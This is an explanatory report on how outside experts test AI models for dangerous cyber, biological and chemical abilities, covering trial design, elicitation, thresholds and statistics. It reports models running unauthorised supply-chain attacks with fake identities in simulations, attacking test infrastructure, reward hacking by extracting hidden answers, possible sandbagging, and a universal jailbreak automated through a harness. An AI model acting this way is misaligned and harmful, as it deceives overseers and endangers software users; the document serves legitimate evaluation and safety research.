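# Testing AI for specific dangerous and defensive abilities with outside experts, and the access this requires

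## What is a capability-specific evaluation, and why involve outside experts?

A capability-specific evaluation tests whether an AI system can perform one defined task or class of tasks, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment, breaking into a company network or repairing a software flaw. This differs from a general benchmark, which ranks models on broad ability. The company that trains a model, its developer, usually runs capability-specific evaluations itself. Since 2023, developers have also let external evaluators (outside organisations or individuals) test their models. Many of these tests draw on domain experts, such as virologists, chemists or professional hackers, who need not know any machine learning.

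### One test from start to finish

In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, set out to test whether an AI model could break into a well-secured company network with no human help. Each of AISI's earlier test networks had contained a weak path for the model to find, but nobody planted one in this network, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test used a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for practice attacks. This range, called Zero Energy, imitated the network of a company producing sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

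The newest model in the test was a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI ran with its cyber safeguards off. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitors and account controls that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

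The decision that such a score bears on is OpenAI's. Under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that ties levels of dangerous ability to required protections, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention;
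- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached it. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. It reserved the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers, with defenders to get access later. AISI's result, published on 1 December, supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. The Zero Energy score came too late to affect the decision on GPT-6 Astra, but it gave a reason to accept the rating that did not depend on OpenAI's own tests.

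AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The setup error is the more serious problem, because OpenAI's definition depends on the targets being *hardened*, and the error left the network slightly less hardened than its designers intended. The number of runs matters less, because twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% (at 95% confidence), which would still be alarming.

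### Three questions that people confuse

Zero Energy measured what a model can do. This is separate from whether the model's safeguards hold against someone trying to get around them, and from how the model tends to behave when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. OpenAI measured all three for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the capability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. To test safeguards, OpenAI tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test behaviour, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises to see whether they would attack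 the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

That zero did not settle the behavioural question. In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) describes the model creating fake identities and pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects during AISI's own tests. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people build on, and nobody had authorised these. The 29.2% doesn't contradict the zero, since the simulations put different temptations in front of the model, but it does show that a clean result in one setting guarantees little in another. OpenAI concedes in a later revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across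 settings.

Confusing these questions can lead to two opposite errors. A model that refuses to hack will score zero on a hacking test, so a tester who leaves the refusals in place may report that the model can't hack when a safeguard is stopping it. This is why AISI wanted the safeguards off. The opposite error is to treat a score from a model tested without safeguards as a forecast of what any member of the public can do with the released version.

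Developers normally test a model's capabilities before its protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a two-stage process in which developers check whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, and must assess its protections only if it does. This order makes sense because a model that lacks a dangerous ability is less of a threat. OpenAI, for example, worries that serious cyber harm could come from a malicious user or from a model acting without authorisation, and a model that cannot hack poses little danger either way.

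Interpreting a score still requires a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and which of those steps the AI would make easier. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI argues that evaluators should design tests around specific pathways to harm. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, for instance, the prompts should read like an inexperienced person's. For such an attacker, evaluators often want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. For a skilled and well-funded attacker, the relevant measure is closer to the model's maximum ability, and the result depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance.

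### One ability, two uses

Attackers and defenders must both find an unknown software flaw before they can exploit or repair it. During OpenAI's tests on recent flaws, Astra discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in an attack. OpenAI then began disclosing both to the software's maintainers. The test provided evidence for tightly restricting the model, and it also helped the maintainers in a small way.

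The same finding led OpenAI both to restrict advanced hacking for ordinary users and to offer that ability to defenders, through a programme named Daybreak Blue. Giving vetted users abilities that the developer withholds from the public is called trusted access. OpenAI said it expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and sometimes to stop legitimate security work.

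In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on a model developed by Anthropic, the government testers at AISI also call AI hacking skills dual use and expect large gains for defence. AISI's own engineers have used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Biological skills are dual use too. A model that can work out why a virus culture failed is useful to a vaccine laboratory and to someone trying to grow a pathogen. But a model's score on attack tasks is only indirect evidence of its defensive value. Zero Energy did not require models to repair anything, and a model might be much better at breaking in than at writing a working patch.

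### Why bring in outsiders

AI developers lack some of the knowledge these evaluations need, and some of that knowledge is secret. AISI notes that detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. A state body can hold such information and build it into a test, which an AI company mostly can't do. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise in specialised and classified areas.

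Another reason to involve outside experts is their independence. A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the results. AISI points out that a conflict of interest can affect which risks are tested for, as well as the results. For example, a company could run all its tests honestly but leave out one that would embarrass it.

Outside experts also bring methods from other fields, such as penetration testing or safety engineering, and look for problems in places the developer's staff have not checked. AISI's supply-chain simulations are a fair example.

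Developers can reasonably reply that their own teams know the model best. The Forum makes this point and treats outside work as a complement to internal testing. If insiders can get more out of a model, a low score from an outsider is weak evidence that an ability is absent, because the outsider may not have known how to elicit it. A high score is still valid if the test is sound, no matter who ran it. In 2024 AISI considered the science too young for any outside test to certify a system as safe.

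The Frontier Model Forum sorts the work of third parties into three functions.

**Confirmation** is a check on the developer's own assessment. An outsider may re-run key tests, especially when a model scored just below a threshold, or review the method. A reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, and whether a set of laboratory questions covers the step that holds back a weapons-maker. A broader review examines the reasoning that led from the evidence to the decision to release the model. Re-running a test requires a near-identical version of the model and the exact original prompts, which are often hard to get, and a review on paper will not catch a bug in the code that ran the test.

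**Robustness** means that an outsider tests the same safety claim with a different method of their choosing. Zero Energy is an example. OpenAI had rated its models on its own evidence, and AISI tested them on a network it built.

In **supplementation**, outsiders design a test in a field the developer doesn't know well, or add capacity in a busy period before a release. This adds knowledge but not necessarily independence. In a common borderline case, a developer runs a test that outsiders wrote. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three developers' reports from spring 2025, which relied partly on biology tests from the nonprofits SecureBio and FutureHouse. The outside experts had written good questions, but the companies ran the tests and reported the results. The paper scored the reports against STREAM, a list of things a report should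 disclose about each test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, in part or in full, for one laboratory-protocol test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

### Who does the work

Government institutes have the widest reach. AISI, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. It can consult the NCSC, and because it tests models from competing developers, it can compare them on the same tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. AISI summarises their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), as finding that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models at hacking.

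Nonprofits tend to focus on one family of risks and develop tests for it over years. SecureBio does this for biology, and METR does so for models' ability to carry out long tasks on their own.

Specialist firms sell skills they practise every day. SpecterOps helped to build Zero Energy, and Gray Swan tested how well GPT-6 Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Irregular, a security company, keeps its own suites of hacking challenges, one of which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on this suite success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite", which tempers the perfect result on Zero Energy. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium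 ones. That may be noise, or Irregular's difficulty grades may not match what is hard for a model.

Individual experts work within all of these arrangements. They spend hours talking to a model, trying to get useful help with a harmful project, and judge its answers, which takes practical experience in the field. They also write the marking schemes for automated tests and provide the human scores used to calibrate automatic graders. According to the Forum, however, few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

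Outside testing before release began on a small scale. In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. By early 2024 AISI had also begun pre-release tests, but critics complained that year that the companies hardly used external evaluators. They said that METR seemed to have had no special access since those two models, and that the only recent public case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator was a limited arrangement between Google DeepMind and AISI. In November and December 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. By 2026 the practice was routine at the largest developers, and the OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra has standing sections for outside tests by AISI and the research organisation Apollo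 Research. The tests also had to keep getting harder, moving from questions in a chat window in 2023 to exercises in which the model had to find a hidden "flag", and then to whole simulated networks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which would take a human about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Zero Energy, a much harder successor to that test, was solved the first time AISI tested the Astra models on it.

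## How is a test of one specific ability designed?

The designers of a test like Zero Energy have to decide who the imagined attacker is, which tasks represent the attack and what score would be alarming. Each decision narrows what the score can mean. Most of the knowledge comes from the domain expert, who knows the field and the people who might do harm in it, and the developer, who knows the model, controls access to it and usually has to act on the result. An external evaluator often acts as an intermediary and runs the test.

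### Start with a decision and a person

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation, advises evaluators to first work out what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A test isn't worth running if every possible result would lead to the same decision.

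For a dangerous ability, the evaluator then writes down the threat model. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous abilities, the assumed attacker has general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field, can question a commercial model repeatedly, and has no laboratory. Because the attacker has no laboratory, the test covers only knowledge and planning. *FUSE* therefore treats a score as a measure of potential, because real harm also depends on the user's intent and on any filters around the model.

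Developers' own thresholds are often vaguer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises them for not specifying whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A model that adds nothing for an expert may still greatly expand what a novice can do. Another model may give advice that would save an expert months but that a novice cannot use.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, some with an unreleased model and some without. They defined "non-expert" separately for each field, setting a maximum level of relevant education and, in every field except the nuclear one, a minimum. Every participant received a one-page profile of the attacker, a target and a fixed budget.

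In that study, Amazon researchers drew the requirements from developers' safety policies, which state the thresholds that a test must help assess. Weapons specialists from the firm Nemesys Insights helped use those requirements to define criteria and realistic attackers. A developer must also explain how people will access the model, including which tools and safeguards come with it.

A test of a defensive ability starts from an intended user and a job, such as a software maintainer who needs a patch that breaks nothing else. The designer should say which errors are worse. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, illustrates this with a hiring tool that can miss strong candidates or let weak ones through. A tool that searches for software flaws has the same trade-off between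 missed flaws and false alarms, and only the people who will handle the alarms can say what the right balance is.

### Find the step where skill is scarce

Most cyberattacks have many steps, and help with an easy step makes little difference. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) therefore looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that require the most time, effort or knowledge. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, along with other records of incidents. From these they derived seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware, and divided each into stages, from scouting the target to achieving the final goal.

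Two kinds of evidence were then used to identify the stages that cost attackers the most: detailed reconstructions of breaches from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, and a study in which experts estimated the relative cost of each stage in historical cases. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are subjective. But incident records only show what attackers did with the AI of the day. A stronger model may open up a stage that nobody had bothered to try, and expert judgement is the only way to anticipate this. The developer's special contribution at this step is its record of misuse, since Google could see how state-linked groups had used its Gemini models.

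The bottleneck also determines what to measure. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could drastically reduce the time, effort and knowledge such stages require. They propose measuring how long the AI takes compared with a person, how reliably it succeeds, how much knowledge its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets.

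### Turn the step into tasks

Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 hacking challenges from an outside firm, Pattern Labs, which had kept them unpublished so that no model could have learned the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11, including four of the eight easy challenges and one of the twelve hard ones. The spread of difficulty is useful because a test that every model passes or every model fails doesn't reveal differences between them.

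A model should also fail a task only if it lacks the ability being tested. If the threat model assumes an experienced programmer, and the AI gets stuck on a step that any programmer could do unaided, its failure is weak evidence about the danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends helping the model with the subtasks that the assumed attacker would already know how to do. A domain expert should choose these hints, because an overly generous one would do the hard part for the model.

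The designer then picks a format:

- **Questions** are cheap and quick to repeat, and suit a bottleneck that consists of knowledge. They show what a model knows under ideal prompting and leave open whether a person could use it.
- **Agent tasks** let the model work through many steps with tools, as on Zero Energy. They suit hacking, where a computer can check whether the attack worked.
- **Trials with people** compare participants who have the model with participants who don't. Only this format measures uplift directly, and it is by far the slowest and most expensive.

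NAAIMES warns that deciding to grade automatically can change what a test measures without its designers noticing, as they gradually favour whatever a machine can score. It recommends choosing automation deliberately and comparing the machine's grades with human grades on a sample.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several problems that AI trials with human participants face and drug trials rarely do: members of the control group may secretly use an AI, and the developer may update the model partway through. The developer can prevent such updates by freezing one version for the length of the trial.

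The trial by Gupta and colleagues had three groups. The first planned with a search engine on one day and revised the plan with the AI on another. The second only planned without the AI, and the third had the AI from the start. This let the team measure the AI's effect on creating a plan separately from its effect on improving one. In at least one field the two effects were statistically significant and opposite, so a trial with only one of the comparisons would have been misleading.

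### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task with ordinary internet access, and that an evaluator wants to know whether an AI raises this to 15%. By convention, the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is approximately

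n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The first factor is about 7.85. The bracket is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.175, and the squared difference is 0.01. So n is 7.85 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01, or about 137.4, and the evaluator needs 138 people per group, or 276 in all.

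The number of people needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. To detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, the evaluator would need about 432 people per group. A trial with 138 per group would miss that rise roughly two times in three. The *Principles and Guidelines* set a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel claims, which raises the requirement for the original 5%-to-15% case from 138 to about 233 per group.

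Evaluators have to guess the success rates in advance, and their guesses can be far off. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) planned a 153-person trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They observed 6.6% and 5.2%, which left the trial too small to rule out a substantial effect. The domain expert's guess at p₁ therefore matters as much as the statistics, and evaluators can check it with a small pilot.

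*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) disputes the emphasis on statistical power. It argues that these studies should describe how different people work with an AI and where the collaboration fails, and that no sample size is objectively right for this purpose. Watching twenty people closely may well teach a designer more about the bottleneck than a yes-or-no result from 276 people. But a developer that has promised to act when uplift crosses a threshold needs an estimate of the uplift, which a study of twenty people can't provide.

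### Set the baseline, the scoring and the threshold in advance

A score of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests models on long tasks, hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks under the same instructions as the AI. They have about five years' experience on average. METR uses their completion times to measure how long each task is, then calculates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are probably too long, because the hired professionals know less about each task than someone who does the job every day.

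Many developers' policies compare a new model with the previous one, which is cheaper than comparing it with people working without AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that a series of small steps, each of which looks acceptable, can then carry a developer past a dangerous level. A baseline of people without AI doesn't change from one model to the next.

When a computer cannot check the answer, domain experts write a rubric that lists what a response must contain to earn each grade. People or another AI model can then apply it. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, two technical experts and two specialists in how violent groups operate graded each attack plan without knowing whether an AI had helped. If two graders in the same specialty gave widely different grades, another expert joined them.

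The same team set its threshold beforehand. Uplift counted as "material" if the AI improved some measure by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the measure's scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The team set a minimum size because even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant in a large enough trial. Only the radiological plans met the threshold. Amazon then added safety training and filters and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the threshold.

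The result depended on the choice of threshold. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the sampled material as expert-level instruction, so all four fields would have exceeded the preset 10% limit if the test had been for instruction at that level. Fixing a threshold early stops a developer from moving it after seeing the results, but it doesn't show that the threshold was right. The team chose its 10% limit in discussion with experts. In general, experts are better judges of how large a gain would matter in practice, and the developer has to commit to what it will do if the model crosses the threshold.

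Some developers leave a safety margin, as Google DeepMind does by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. These are meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The margin helps only if the test comes close to measuring the model's real ability, and according to the same review, the company does not justify its claim to have tried as hard as an attacker would to draw out that ability.

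NAAIMES describes preregistering a test as best practice. Before they start setting up the model, the evaluators write a plan for the experiments and a draft of the report, and get both reviewed and approved.

### Draw out the ability

An AI agent works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and retries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is largely about how the harness can change a result. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available to the model. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model's ability.

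OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different set-up:

| Claim | Harness and budget | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | The strongest credible set-up that a capable user would have | Why the set-up is a fair stand-in for such a user |
| Model A does better than model B | Same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | What the shared harness may leave out |
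| These safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the adversary in the threat model | Which safeguards faced the attack, and how much effort the attackers made |

The first two kinds conflict. METR keeps its tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses fixed within a batch of estimates, so that a difference in score reflects a difference between models, but a harness that is fair to all models may still be poor for a particular one. OpenAI's example of the third kind is AISI's work on GPT-5.5. Testers found one jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, then built a harness that reapplied it automatically throughout a long task. A tester typing prompts by hand could have missed how much harm the jailbreak allowed. OpenAI adds that testing with a larger budget than an attacker would ever have can exaggerate the danger from that attacker.

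Budgets matter because a model can do more with more computing. Evaluators usually measure the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites an AISI test on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at 100 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a similar pattern on shorter hacking tasks, about 8% of which models solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. AISI estimates that the leading models could complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks 14 hours long at the same success rate with 50 million.

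A small token budget limits models most on long tasks, which need the most tokens and are often the ones that worry people. AISI and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) both recommend reporting ability as a curve across budgets. But more computing does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

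The effort a test requires depends on the attacker it assumes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* recommends that evaluators match their budget and methods to that attacker's sophistication and record the match before testing. It suggests that many tests do not meet this standard because they spend trivial sums to estimate what well-funded groups could do.

Trying many prompts and settings creates the opposite risk: the set-up may fit the test questions so closely that the score overstates the model's ability. NAAIMES recommends splitting the tasks three ways: two to five for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is over. This is sound, but it leaves a small test with few tasks for the final score. With 100 tasks, only about 22 might remain, and a result of 50% on 22 tasks has a margin of error of about 21 percentage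 points either way. Domain experts may need months to write 100 good tasks, so evaluators will be tempted to reuse them. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more.

The developer can help most at this step. OpenAI says it gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex, its coding agent. This makes a weak result less likely to be caused by a poor set-up. Evaluators should treat this as a minimum, because if they try only what the developer suggests, they will miss whatever the developer missed. Domain experts can add tools that practitioners use, and can tell when a model has failed for a trivial reason that a real attacker would quickly fix.

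### Check that the score means what it seems to mean

OpenAI lists five hazards that evaluators should look for, and the first, **reward hacking**, has changed published numbers the most. A model that reward-hacks gets credit through a shortcut, such as finding the answer file, without doing the task. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some of the successes were cheats.

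The next model METR examined for OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR (2026) did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be due to the test.

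**Refusals** lower a score without showing whether the model can do the task, and OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many results were spoiled by refusals. **Contamination**, where a model has seen the tasks in training or finds the answers online, raises the score. Unpublished tasks are the best protection. A developer can also search its training data for the tasks, but outsiders usually can't see that data. **Broken problems** have a missing file, a wrong answer key or an unstated requirement. A domain expert who works through each task before the model does will catch many of these.

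The last hazard, **sandbagging**, is deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for it by giving the model reason to believe that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those cases its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. A model that thinks it is being tested for sandbagging has a reason not to sandbag, so the correct answers are weaker evidence against sandbagging than they seem. Evaluators with deeper access to a model have more ways to check for it.

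METR runs each task six times, uses software and human readers to flag suspicious runs, and then has several people review them. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

### State the claim, and its price

OpenAI wants the final report to identify the kind of claim, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for each hazard. It also recommends reporting the expected cost per success when evaluators have made repeated attempts.

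Suppose each attempt costs $40 in computing and succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker will need 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 attempts on average, so a success costs an average of 20 × $40 = $800. Almost any criminal could afford that, so a 5% success rate is not reassuring. The number of attempts needed varies widely, however. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and an attacker who wants to be 95% sure of success must budget for 59 attempts, which cost $2,360.

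The calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the computing it uses. But a failed break-in may alert the target, which is one reason the absence of defenders matters in a test like Zero Energy. The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and an average can hide differences between tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a 5% average means that a model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, retrying does not help. Evaluators should therefore calculate the cost separately for each task.

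### How the governments' guidance compares

The OpenAI playbook and the NAAIMES guidance, completed two months later, both tie the choice of set-up to the purpose of the test, warn that weak elicitation understates ability, and tell evaluators to look for cheating and contamination. The NAAIMES guidance is stricter about research method. It covers preregistration, keeping tuning tasks separate from final ones, and calculating how many tasks the test needs, none of which has a counterpart in the OpenAI playbook.

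The guidance is much narrower, however. It covers only existing automated tests, and leaves out agent tasks, assessment by domain experts, trials with people, tests of safeguards and the construction of new tests. Those parts of the work depend most on outside experts. AISI says the network will give particular attention to agents in its next round. Until then, an evaluator who wants to test a hacking agent will find more practical help in OpenAI's document. OpenAI's models are among those being tested, so it has an interest in how people read the scores, but most of its advice would raise measured ability and so make models look more dangerous.

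### Can a failed test show that an ability is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt, tool or harness. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of common memory flaws in its first published test. With a better harness, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. AISI's results on token budgets support the argument. No model it tested finished the attack on its simulated network, "The Last Ones", with a budget below 30 million tokens.

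One reply is that most decisions require only a bound, such as "an attacker with this harness and this much money will probably fail", rather than proof that the ability is absent. For example, if 60 independent attempts at $40 each all fail, then at 95% confidence the true success rate with that set-up is below about 5%, and the expected cost of a success is above roughly $800.

Even this is weaker than it sounds, because a success rate just under 5% would still give an attacker with $480, enough for 12 attempts, about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this attacker's chance is below 5%, the evaluator would need about 700 failures in a row, at a cost of $28,000. A useful bound can therefore cost the evaluator far more than the attack would cost the attacker, which supports the complaint that testing budgets are trivial.

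The calculation also assumes a fixed harness, but the jump from 5% to 71% came from changing the harness. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until a model stops solving harder tasks. That would answer the objection about money but not fully answer the one about method. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* points out that a score may level off because of how the test lets the model work.

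Barnett and Thiergart concede that a test for misuse by people could in principle be good enough. The evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out the ability, and a developer can give them advantages, such as a version without safety training or the chance to train the model further on the dangerous task. The evaluators lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it. Barnett and Thiergart don't concede this for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

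METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of a bounded claim. METR did not get a time horizon it trusted from its own test, but it still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. The conclusion was usable, but it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI progress.

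## How have outside experts tested biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking abilities?

A hacking test can let a model carry out a whole attack, because the target is a simulated network. Nobody can responsibly do the same with a pathogen, a chemical weapon or a bomb, so experts in those fields use substitutes, such as written questions, harmless laboratory work or tests of the ability to recognise a dangerous conversation. How well a result indicates real harm depends largely on how closely the substitute resembles the dangerous activity.

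### Virology questions that experts find hard

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical virology, specifically which laboratory method to use and what has probably gone wrong when an experiment fails. Textbooks explain how a procedure should go, but people mostly learn why it fails by working in a lab. Questions about failures are therefore closer to the difficulties a would-be attacker would face than factual questions are. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Of its 279 questions, 172 require interpreting an image.

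Experts scored only 21.1% on the other 107 questions. One possible reason is that virologists specialise, and someone who works with one family of viruses may never have used the methods for another. Ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key would also lower the experts' score, so reviewing the questions matters as much as writing them.

By the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial in February 2026, leading models had overtaken experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. The Beam report, from November, places its own model among the highest scorers on the VCT. That result covers only the 107 text questions, and the report cautions against treating it as a score on the full test. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points either way, so the text questions can't rank models that are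 a few points apart. Without images, they also don't test the ability to judge by eye whether something looks right, which laboratory work constantly requires.

A related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. This choice of pathogens makes the test more relevant to the threat of biological weapons, but it still measures only knowledge.

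Written tests also wear out as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this for the research institute RAND with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version of the method, the probability of a correct answer is

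P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a = 1 and two models have abilities of 4 and 5, their chances of answering an easy question (b = 0) correctly are 98.2% and 99.3%, so the question barely distinguishes them. On a hard question (b = 4.5), their chances are 38% and 62%.

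Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information, though a smaller set still distinguishes between models. Models' recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. A benchmark's average score can therefore rise slowly while models improve quickly on these tasks.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

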